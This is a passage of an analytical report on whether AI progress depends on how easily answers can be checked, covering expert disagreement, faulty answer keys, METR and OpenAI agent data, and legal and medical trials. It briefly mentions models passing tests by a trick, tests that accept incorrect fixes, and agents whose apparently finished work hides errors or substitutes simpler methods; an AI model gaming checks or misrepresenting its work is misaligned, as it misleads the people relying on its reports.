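Experts also disagree when they examine patients or specimens themselves. In research that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall and 48% on atypia, where cells look abnormal but not clearly cancerous. When pathologists reread atypia specimens later, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. When psychiatrists tested a diagnostic manual, their agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28.

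In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists in skin pathology reviewed 73 growths that were either a type of carcinoma or a common wart, and all six agreed on 43 of them (59%). If each specialist were right 90% of the time and erred independently, all six would agree on 53%, close to the observed rate. But they would split three against three on only about one of the 73 growths, and they did so on five. Disagreement was concentrated in a few hard cases, which lowers the ceiling toward the rate of agreement.

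In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues examined how expert disagreement affects AI scores. Their systems had to identify which of 419 skin conditions a photograph showed. Several dermatologists had ranked the possible conditions for each case. The usual way to turn these rankings into one label is to give a condition 1 point each time a dermatologist ranks it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, then pick the condition with the most points.

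Scoring against a single label can hide whether an AI system considered a serious alternative. In one case, six dermatologists' rankings give 3.5 points to hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and 3.33 to melanoma, a dangerous cancer, if tied conditions each receive full points. The label would then be hemangioma. Two AI systems listed hemangioma among their three guesses, so both would get full marks, even though only one also listed melanoma.

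Stutz and colleagues instead generated many plausible sets of probabilities from the rankings and averaged each system's score over them. Under one of their statistical models, the first system's guesses included the most likely condition 70% of the time and the second's 100%. Across the whole dataset, at least a quarter of cases had substantially uncertain labels, and accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which plausible labels the researchers used.

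They also found that conventional scoring usually overstated performance, so disagreement doesn't always lower scores. When answers are scored against a single label, a system can also get credit for being right on a case where the experts were unsure.

### What second opinions measure

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary care clinicians referred them to an academic medical center. The final diagnosis was the same in 12% of cases, more precise in 66% and distinctly different in 21%.

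The 12% figure is a poor estimate of how often doctors agree, because clinicians refer the patients they are unsure about and the specialists can order more tests. A more precise diagnosis can also be consistent with the first. The review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* describes a program that gave patients second opinions on request. The second doctor confirmed 57% of diagnoses, clarified 17% and changed 15%. The two studies' confirmation rates differ by 45 points, but their combined rates of confirmed and clarified diagnoses are similar, at 78% for the referrals and 74% for the program.

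Results differ between groups of patients. *Second opinion for degenerative spinal conditions* found that the second diagnosis matched the first for 53% of 485 patients. Such percentages can't be used to rank medical fields by how much their experts disagree unless the studies define disagreement the same way and include a similar mix of cases.

Among lung cancer patients in the review, second doctors differed from the first on 9% of diagnoses, 13% of cancer stages and 37% of treatment recommendations. A laboratory can examine a lung tumor's cell type, but recommending surgery also means weighing a longer life against the risks of the operation. A benchmark that tests only diagnosis would therefore leave out treatment recommendations, where these doctors disagreed most.

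### Scoring answers against a range of opinion

Script concordance testing, which medical schools have used for decades, scores answers without requiring experts to agree on one. Test-takers read a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then judge how a new piece of information changes the likelihood or suitability of that option. A panel of experts answers first. In the standard scoring method, the panel's most common answer earns full credit, and other answers earn credit in proportion to how many panelists chose them.

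Suppose that six of ten panelists say the new information makes a diagnosis more likely, three say it changes nothing and one says it makes the diagnosis less likely. The three answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points. A model can score 100% by always choosing the most popular answer, while experts who split the same way would average 77%, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.77.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 750 such questions. The questions come from ten datasets across several countries and specialties, nine of them previously unreleased, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. Models including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek often did worse than senior residents, doctors near the end of specialist training, AusDoc reported in *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*.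 The researchers attributed the models' weaker results to overconfidence.

McCoy also said that the models gave too much weight to trivial details and failed to change their conclusions when information about the patient changed. ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that he found some methods of making models more helpful had increased their overconfidence.

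These models scored well on ordinary medical exams, so the result suggests that questions with one right answer had hidden a weakness. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The scoring method also treats the most popular answer as the best one. If most of the panel follows an outdated habit, the answer chosen by the minority who have read the new research gets only partial credit.

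A program can apply the panel's credits in a moment, so developers could use them as a training reward for questions that rest on judgment. Recruiting a panel to answer every question would be slow.

### Judges who hear similar cases

American asylum decisions are unusually good data on legal disagreement, because clerks often assign cases at random. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, examined 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, along with appeals. They found very large differences in how often individual officials granted asylum. An applicant's chances also depended strongly on having a lawyer, and on the judge's gender and earlier career.

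*Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts some of these data, in which female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Women who had worked for a nongovernmental organization granted it in 64% of cases, compared with about 35% for men who had worked in government or for the immigration service.

If women and men heard equivalent cases, a female and a male judge given the same case would reach different decisions at least 17% of the time, the difference between their grant rates of 54% and 37%. The figure could be much higher, because two judges who each grant half their cases might grant different ones. It could also be lower, because cases are randomly assigned only within a court, and women may have sat in courts with stronger cases. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* (2016), by TRAC, a research organization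 that collects government records, counts only differences that the incoming cases don't explain. It reports that these differences had grown.

### Errors, values and open questions

Disagreement between judges can have three causes, and each calls for a different reference label.

- One judge may have made an error, such as overlooking a document or misreading a precedent. The label should then be the answer both would give after seeing what was missed.
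- The judges may accept the same facts and law but hold different values. One may care more about the danger to an applicant, the other about consistent enforcement. A label then records whose values the test's makers adopted.
- The law may leave the question open. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* describes asylum as a discretionary form of relief over which individual judges have considerable authority. Where either decision is lawful, a test that accepts only one will mark down a lawful answer.

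Random errors would not vary with a judge's former employer, as asylum decisions do, so values or the use of discretion seem to explain part of the difference between judges. By contrast, the physicians who graded HealthBench showed little consistent difference from one another. Different values also can't explain why pathologists contradicted their own earlier readings.

Researchers could separate these causes directly by showing two experts the same case twice, then letting them discuss it. If either expert changes their mind between readings or after seeing an overlooked fact, the disagreement came from error. If both still hold their positions, lawyers could ask whether any binding rule decides the case. None of the asylum data come from such an experiment.

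Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared GPT-4o with judges on a simulated war crimes appeal. They varied whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students had behaved similarly in the same experiment, while sympathy, but not precedent, had swayed professional judges. Trying different prompts did not make GPT-4o decide more like the judges.

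GPT-4o would score higher than the judges in this experiment if the reference label were based on legal doctrine, but lower if it were based on the judges' decisions. A Washington Post article, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. Legal doctrine treats sympathy for the defendant as irrelevant to the appeal, so the judges' behavior would be an error by that standard, but someone who thinks justice requires mercy could call it good judgment. The experiment can't show which view is right, and it covers only one case and one older model.

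Neither *Refugee Roulette* nor *Judge AI* measures how often lawyers agree when grading an AI system's legal work. A comparison with HealthBench would require two lawyers to apply the same criteria to the same answers without seeing each other's grades.

### Errors in mathematical answer keys

Fields with checkable answers also have faulty labels. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a program compares a model's answer with the key. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most flags were valid (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). In June, it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

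Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board, and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty answer key had therefore understated what models could do in mathematics.

Faulty labels alone are unlikely to explain why measured progress has been slower in medicine than in mathematics, because they would reduce measured gains by similar amounts in both fields. If a third of the old mathematics problems had answers that no correct solution could match, measured gains were a third smaller than real ones. On yes-or-no questions with the level of disagreement found in HealthBench, measured gains would be smaller by between a quarter and just under half, depending on how concentrated the disagreement was.

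Faults can also raise scores, such as when a software benchmark's tests pass an incorrect fix. Even formal proofs depend on the problem being stated correctly. Epoch AI had AI systems translate 18 of a set of 68 open mathematical problems into the proof language Lean, and *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* warns that errors may remain.

Mathematics stands out for how well experts can repair a faulty answer. Of the problems Epoch AI changed, it corrected 92% and discarded 8%. Mathematicians who find a mistake in a derivation can usually agree on the right result, but two oncologists who have discussed a patient at length may still recommend different treatments.

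### A limit on scores or a limit on learning

Errors in expert labels can limit a model's test score more than they limit what it can learn. Suppose a developer trains a model on many diagnoses, each from one expert who is right 90% of the time and errs independently. Among similar cases, nine labels in ten will be correct, so the model can learn to give the correct diagnosis every time. It will then be more accurate than any of the experts, but will still score 90% on a test labeled by one of them. Random errors in a reward likewise slow reinforcement learning without reversing it, as long as the grader favors correct answers overall.

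If all the experts misdiagnose the same rare disease, a model trained on their labels learns to misdiagnose it too, and more labels from the same experts reinforce the error. The model can still score 100% on the test, because the answer key contains the same mistake. High agreement among experts therefore makes training and testing easier, but it doesn't guarantee that the model acquires expertise.

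When experts hold different values, a model can learn how common each view is and what each one recommends, but it can't learn from the labels which view is right. A developer who trains it on the majority's answers has chosen the majority's view over the others.

Experts can therefore fall short of agreement, the first of Wei's criteria for verifiability, for two reasons. When they disagree because of independent errors, the goal is still clear, but developers have to pay for more labels. More labels won't produce an answer key that all the experts accept if they still disagree after correcting their errors.

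### Comparing the remedies

A panel is the simplest way to reduce independent errors, though it can't remove errors the experts share. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect model would score 97.2% against the panel's answers instead of 90% against a single expert's. With 60% of experts favoring surgery and the rest split 30/10 between two other options, a large panel would nearly always choose surgery, and a model that always chose it would score close to 100%. But the label would no longer reflect that the experts were as divided as before.

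Researchers can also use a panel to compare a model with a person under equal conditions. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) requires diagnoses from three dermatologists for each case, to compare both the models and one dermatologist with the other two. This excludes many cases. Of the 716 cases with three reviews, all three dermatologists found the images usable in 318, and the researchers could reconstruct labels for only 78 of those. These 78 had more diagnoses each and lower confidence than the 240 left out, so they aren't typical.

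In adjudication, experts discuss a disputed case or someone else decides it. This works well when the disagreement comes from an oversight, but the resulting label can make the experts look more accurate than they are. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports agreement as balanced F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights met and unmet criteria equally. Two physicians scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated label.

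On a yes-or-no question, an adjudicator who keeps every answer the two physicians agree on must side with one of them whenever they differ. The physicians' accuracy rates against the final label therefore add up to 1 plus their rate of agreement. Balanced F1 need not follow this rule exactly, but it does here (0.858 + 0.898 = 1 + 0.756). Two people answering by coin toss would agree half the time and average 75% accuracy against a label made this way. So the high scores result partly from the method, and they don't show how often either physician was right.

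Distributional scoring keeps the whole range of expert opinion. The model gives a probability for each treatment, and its score depends on how well these probabilities match the experts' choices. One common rule takes the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for the expert's choice, 0 for the others), squares it and adds up the squares. If 60% of experts choose surgery and the rest split 30/10 between two other treatments, a model that puts 100% on surgery receives an average penalty of 0.80, while one that reports 60/30/10 receives 0.54, the lowest possible. Unlike an ordinary answer key, this rule rewards a model for reporting how divided the experts are.

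*The problem with the 'truth'* (2026) recommends labels of this kind for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows elsewhere in the body. These labels cost more because several experts have to judge every case. An expert's error also counts as a legitimate opinion until someone identifies it.

Later outcomes can reveal errors that a whole profession shares. If patients with a supposedly harmless growth keep developing cancer, the original diagnoses were wrong, however many doctors agreed on them. But outcomes take time, and physical evidence may conflict. In endometriosis, scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often support different conclusions. In law, the later outcome may be an appeal ruling, which is another judge's opinion. Outcomes also can't settle conflicts of values. They can show that a treatment gave a patient four more months, but not whether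 those months were worth the side effects.

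## Trials and observation of professional work

Clients and colleagues usually have to judge professional work without an answer key, and they may take weeks to notice a mistake in a legal memo or a piece of software. Studies of real work can therefore include the hard-to-check tasks that benchmarks leave out. The most detailed figures come from AI companies' own research departments, where much of the work is software. Researchers have also run a few controlled trials in law and medicine.

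### METR's tests of judgment

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements of models' time horizons on software tasks. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons double about every 3.6 months, but that models do worse where feedback is unclear and slow.

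In one task, a model designs an evaluation, meaning a test of some AI ability, and METR researchers score the design. Scoring is slow because a researcher has to work out what the test would measure and whether a model could pass it by a trick. In another task, the model scores philosophical arguments, which it did less well than humans. This task is probably based on the dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) used when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 that September. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs. Easy checking evidently hasn't been enough to bring models up to human level here, though developers may never have trained them on such ratings.

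The results on evaluation design are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar marks a competent design and METR needs more than that to use one. For example, a competent design could duplicate a test METR already has. The account doesn't define the bar, so it is unclear whether the best designs had any practical value.

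Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it is still progress on a task with no automatic grader. Nobody can tell whether this progress is slower than progress in coding, because the ratings don't convert into hours of human work. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Agents given whole research projects also did better at engineering than at judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These authors knew their subjects unusually well, but they had already chosen an approach, which could have made them less receptive to a different one. Two projects are enough to show that good engineering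 doesn't guarantee good research, but too few to estimate how often the research fails.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

A larger set of observations comes from requests that OpenAI's researchers make to coding agents in their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

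Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for specific tasks with figures for broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The two sets may overlap.

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
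| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. If ease of checking determined success, this code should rank near the top of the table and communication near the bottom.

The score may be low partly because serving code is harder to check than a programming exercise. It has to be fast, use memory well and work with many other programs on many machines. A test suite can confirm that the code answers a sample request correctly without revealing that it slows down when thousands of people use it. TechRadar reports that agents struggle with software quality, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

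The kinds of work also differ in difficulty, and the table doesn't compare tasks of equal length. Checking on a training run may take minutes, while changing a serving system may take days. An agent may also score well on monitoring without detecting any problems. If 75 of 100 runs are healthy, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 75% of the time.

Errors in code are also easier to notice than errors in communication. A faulty server crashes, but a colleague may accept a slightly misleading summary and never learn what was wrong with it. Communication could then score higher because people catch fewer of its failures. Researchers who trust agents with code will also give them harder coding tasks, which may add to the difference.

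The ranking is therefore evidence against the idea that every task in a checkable field is easy for AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of checkability itself, because nobody rated how easily each task could be checked or compared tasks of equal difficulty.

### Which tasks enter the figures

In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI describes how it measured success from January to July. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

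Excluding uncertain outcomes may remove many of the tasks that would best test the verifiability hypothesis, because such outcomes are probably most common where work is hardest to check. The published success rate could also be wrong. If agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 have an uncertain outcome, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

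Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. In the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and an intervention can be a small clarification or the idea that solves the problem. OpenAI describes its November figures as the rate at which agents succeed on their own, and it changed its methods between the two reports, so their figures can't be read as a single trend.

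Agents may also have succeeded more often because researchers gave them more computation. According to OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. In October the figure was $2,400, according to the November report. Some of the additional computation went to more tasks, but some may have gone to longer reasoning or repeated attempts at the same task.

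Researchers still choose which tasks to give agents. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that agents wrote in the September data. Agents may be poor at planning, or researchers may prefer to do it themselves, and a success rate isn't enough to tell which when few people delegate planning.

### Tidy benchmarks and untidy work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI data to criticize forecasts based on METR's benchmark. He argues that tests a machine can score select for clear-cut tasks and leave out the messy parts of real work, even within computer science. By his estimate, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

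Predictions from general benchmark scores give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. METR usually hires skilled professionals who have never seen the project, and Naam notes that they may take as much as ten times longer than an experienced employee would. Dividing the predictions by ten would still leave them three to four times too high.

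Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a related criticism by quoting METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks can be scored automatically, and they involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few require careful use of a limited resource or heavily penalize a single mistake. Any of the last three differences could make real work harder without making it harder to check. In chess against a strong opponent, for example, one mistake can lose the game, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won.

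Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. A rough calculation shows why the choice of 80% matters. METR's curve relates success to the logarithm of task length. One can draw the same kind of curve through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric middles of their ranges. The curves give these task lengths:

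| Success rate | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Progress on real work was almost as fast as METR's latest trend at a success rate of 35%, but very slow at 80%. The last row is the least reliable because it comes from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, but it is consistent with Naam's claim of slow growth at 80%.

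Both can be true because the curve became flatter. Agents improved greatly on long tasks they had usually failed, but would still often fail short ones. Vague instructions and broken tools could cause this pattern, since they can ruin a ten-minute task as easily as a five-hour one. If more than a fifth of requests are impossible as written, no agent can reach an 80% success rate.

Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how reliably agents do real work. It is weaker evidence about verifiability, because real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in context and clarity as well as in how easily someone can check them. Researchers could separate these causes by taking a sample of failed requests, adding the missing background to half of them and running the agents again. If most of the failures in that half disappeared, missing context would be the main problem.

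### Legal work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which upper-level law students worked on six realistic legal tasks. They were randomly assigned to use OpenAI's o1-preview, Vincent AI (a legal product that retrieves legal sources), or no AI.

Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose significantly in five of the six tasks. The significant gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The effects were particularly strong for complex tasks such as writing a persuasive letter and analyzing a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), neither of which has an answer that a program could easily check.

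Earlier research with GPT-4 found that AI made legal work faster but did not consistently improve it. The newer result suggests that models got better at legal work over the period when OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. That would be consistent with skills transferring from training on mathematics and code, but the studies used different tasks and participants, and o1-preview may have had other training that helped.

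The students could also check the model's output themselves, as an automatic grader otherwise would. For example, a student could ask the model for three arguments and use only the best one. The trial therefore measured the combined performance of student and model, and it can't show how well the model would write the letter alone.

Students who used o1-preview included some invented material in their work, while those who used Vincent AI included about as much as students without AI. This gives some support to the view that access to documents removes one obstacle in law. But the two tools differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

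The participants were students working on prepared assignments, and no client depended on the result. A practicing lawyer also has to decide which facts to collect and whether to bring the case.

### Medical work

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's reasoning models with doctors on several kinds of clinical reasoning. A later version added real patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. The model and two attending physicians each gave second opinions from the written records at three stages of care, and other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing their source.

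When patients arrived and their records contained the least information, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of them, compared with roughly half for the two physicians. The model's lead was smaller by the time patients were admitted. Diagnosing from an incomplete record takes a good deal of judgment, so this is evidence that models can do well at judgment-heavy tasks.

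However, nurses and doctors had already examined the patients and chosen what to write down. The physicians in the comparison had only the text, so they lacked an advantage they would have had at the bedside. A diagnosis is also one of the easier clinical judgments to check, because later tests often show what was wrong.

Models can lose much of this ability when they have to get the information from an untrained person. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what condition might be responsible and where to seek care. Some could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they liked.

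| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants who used models did no better than the control group. Models and people were scored against the same reference answers, so the difficulty of checking answers can't explain the gap of about 60 percentage points between them in identifying conditions. Participants often gave the models incomplete information and didn't always act on the correct suggestions they received. The models were from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones.

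Doctors may use AI advice more effectively. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya by whether the clinician had access to a tool based on an OpenAI model. The tool reviewed the clinician's notes and flagged possible errors. Independent physicians who rated the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

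That study is closer to ordinary medical practice than any exam, but OpenAI took part in it, and the raters judged written documentation. If the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement might have been in the notes rather than the care.

### Comparing occupations

Separate trials in law and medicine can't show in which profession AI is further behind, because they use different tasks and measures. GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses one method for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals compare a model's document, spreadsheet or other product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

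The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Most of these products have no single correct answer, so models can improve quickly on work that an expert has to judge. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which progress requires an automatic check.

An overall win rate doesn't show whether AI improved more on software developers' tasks than on lawyers', which is the comparison needed here. Separate rates for each occupation would also be hard to interpret, because a 60% win rate in one profession may reflect a weaker human answer or a grader who cares more about presentation. Graders also disagree, which pulls the measured rates toward 50%.

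GDPval also gives the model a complete assignment with the necessary files. A lawyer's task may be to write a memo on a stated question, but in practice much of the difficulty is finding out what the client needs. The tasks are therefore still tidy in much the way Naam criticizes, even though GDPval does not rely on an automatic grader.

### Self-reports and controlled comparisons

Much of the evidence about AI at work depends on what companies and their employees report. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that employees using the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Those estimates came from informal polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Over the previous year, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times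 as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The two numbers are compatible, since a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for computers to finish an experiment. But employees may also be comparing their speed with an imagined version of work they would never have done without AI. Asking people how much faster they feel is a poor way to compare coding with work that relies on judgment, because they may notice time saved on code more readily than time spent correcting bad advice.

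The benchmark figure has the opposite weakness, because it rests on well-specified tests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from the study, and that one of the company's co-founders called the material proprietary. So outsiders can't examine whether less checkable research sped up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

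A randomized comparison avoids relying on people's impressions. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active work to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tuned a model (gave an existing model further training). Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

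Researchers can check the result of this task with a clock, so the pilot covers only the checkable side of the comparison. They could give other participants the same two models and eight hours to write legal advice, then have lawyers grade drafts from every hour without knowing which model each participant had used. A much smaller speed-up in law would fit the hypothesis. To test whether ease of checking was the cause, researchers would also need legal tasks that took equally long but differed in how easily lawyers could tell a good answer from a bad one.

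## Cases that the hypothesis predicts wrongly

Apparent exceptions to a broad claim about AI are easy to find, so it helps to set a rule for what counts as one. A checkable task counts against the verifiability hypothesis if people have already solved it, a program can score answers in seconds, and the best AI score rises by less than 1 in log-odds over a year (about the rise from 27% to 50%). A task without an answer key counts against the hypothesis if AI goes from trailing skilled people to beating them within a few years. The threshold of 1 is arbitrary, but without a threshold any low score could be mistaken for slow progress.

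ARC-AGI-3 seemed to be an exception to the hypothesis in March 2026, but no longer did by September. It places a model in simple games without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. In March, the best model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, even though a program can check every result. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9%, but Astra reached it on a different harness, with features that OpenAI designed.

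Designers often choose tasks for a new test because current models fail at them, which is another reason a low early score is weak evidence.

### Reading clocks

ClockBench tests whether models can read analog clocks. Its creator, Alek Safar, drew 180 clocks with 36 face designs and wrote 720 questions about them. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best of 11 models scored 13.3% at launch, while five people averaged 89.1%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* later reported a top model score of 50.1%.

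That is a gain of 1.88 in log-odds in less than a year, so by the rule above clock reading is not an exception. Models are still bad at it, but they have improved quickly. It is still odd that systems able to win a gold medal in mathematics misread a clock half the time, and the rival explanations differ in how well they account for this.

Missing context and delayed feedback can't be the cause, because the picture of the clock contains everything the model needs and a program can score the answer at once. A shortage of training material is also unlikely to be a lasting obstacle, because a developer could use a program to draw a million clock faces and record the time on each at almost no cost. Researchers quoted by IEEE Spectrum (2025) stress that models need training and testing on varied inputs.

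Perception explains errors in clock reading better than verifiability does. The blogger synthsentience found in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels, but that accuracy drops sharply when the tip stops short of them. The hour hand usually stops short, which makes it harder to read than the minute hand. The same problem may affect any dial with a pointer, such as a pressure gauge.

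The leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* also contains a result that fits badly with the idea that training on checkable problems helps with checkable tasks in general. Versions of a model that reason at length scored far below versions that answer more directly:

| Model | Direct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-VL 235B | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.8% | 11.1% |

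The versions may differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that reasoning caused the drop. ClockBench suggests the task may require reasoning about the image itself instead of about text. If a model misreads the hour hand, even careful reasoning in words will only build on that mistake.

Investment probably matters too, since few customers pay for clock reading. Chess is a clearer example. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with only the result of each game as its reward, and beat the strongest chess program of the time. Chess results can be checked and computers can master the game, so if a language model plays badly, its developer may have given it little practice.

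### Replicating astrophysics papers

Among the checkable tasks, replicating astrophysics papers comes closest to a real exception. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the numerical results of 20 published papers, divided into 111 tasks. One of the easiest is to count the stars in a catalog that have reliable measurements and lie within a certain distance of the Sun (the answer is 864,268). The hardest could take an expert several weeks. A program checks whether the agent's numbers match the published ones within a margin set by each paper's authors.

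Three generations of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged 19%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) averaged 22%, each with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The gain was 0.18 in log-odds over seven months, or about 0.3 a year, well below the threshold. But these results stop in 2025, and scores can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months.

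The agents' mistakes suggest that they scored low because they lacked context. They left out steps that an astrophysicist would know to include, overlooked details in the documentation, or replaced the paper's method with a simpler one. Perception can't explain the low scores, because the researchers removed the figures and asked for numbers. Memory played little part, since models that had to guess without running code were right less than 9% of the time.

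Agents do much better when they receive more of that context. In CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing papers from computer science, social science and medicine, they get the papers' original code. The organizers declared the test solved on its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, after Claude Opus 4.5 did very well with improved software around the model. It did so well partly because the organizers had corrected some grading errors.

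In some fields, agents can often replicate results even without the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analyses in 48 social science papers. For the three best agents, more than 85% of the results had the same sign as the original, and more than 70% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These agents were newer than those tested in astrophysics, and the standard was looser, since a coin toss would get the sign right half the time. Still, replications are about as easy to check in social science as in astrophysics, so verifiability can't explain the difference in results.

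Slow attempts may also hold back training. Wei's five criteria cover the time it takes to check an answer but not the time it takes to produce one. A program can grade a replication in a moment, but an agent may spend up to six hours attempting it. Wei calls speed of iteration critical and says it is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Developers who adopt his criteria should therefore add the length of an attempt.

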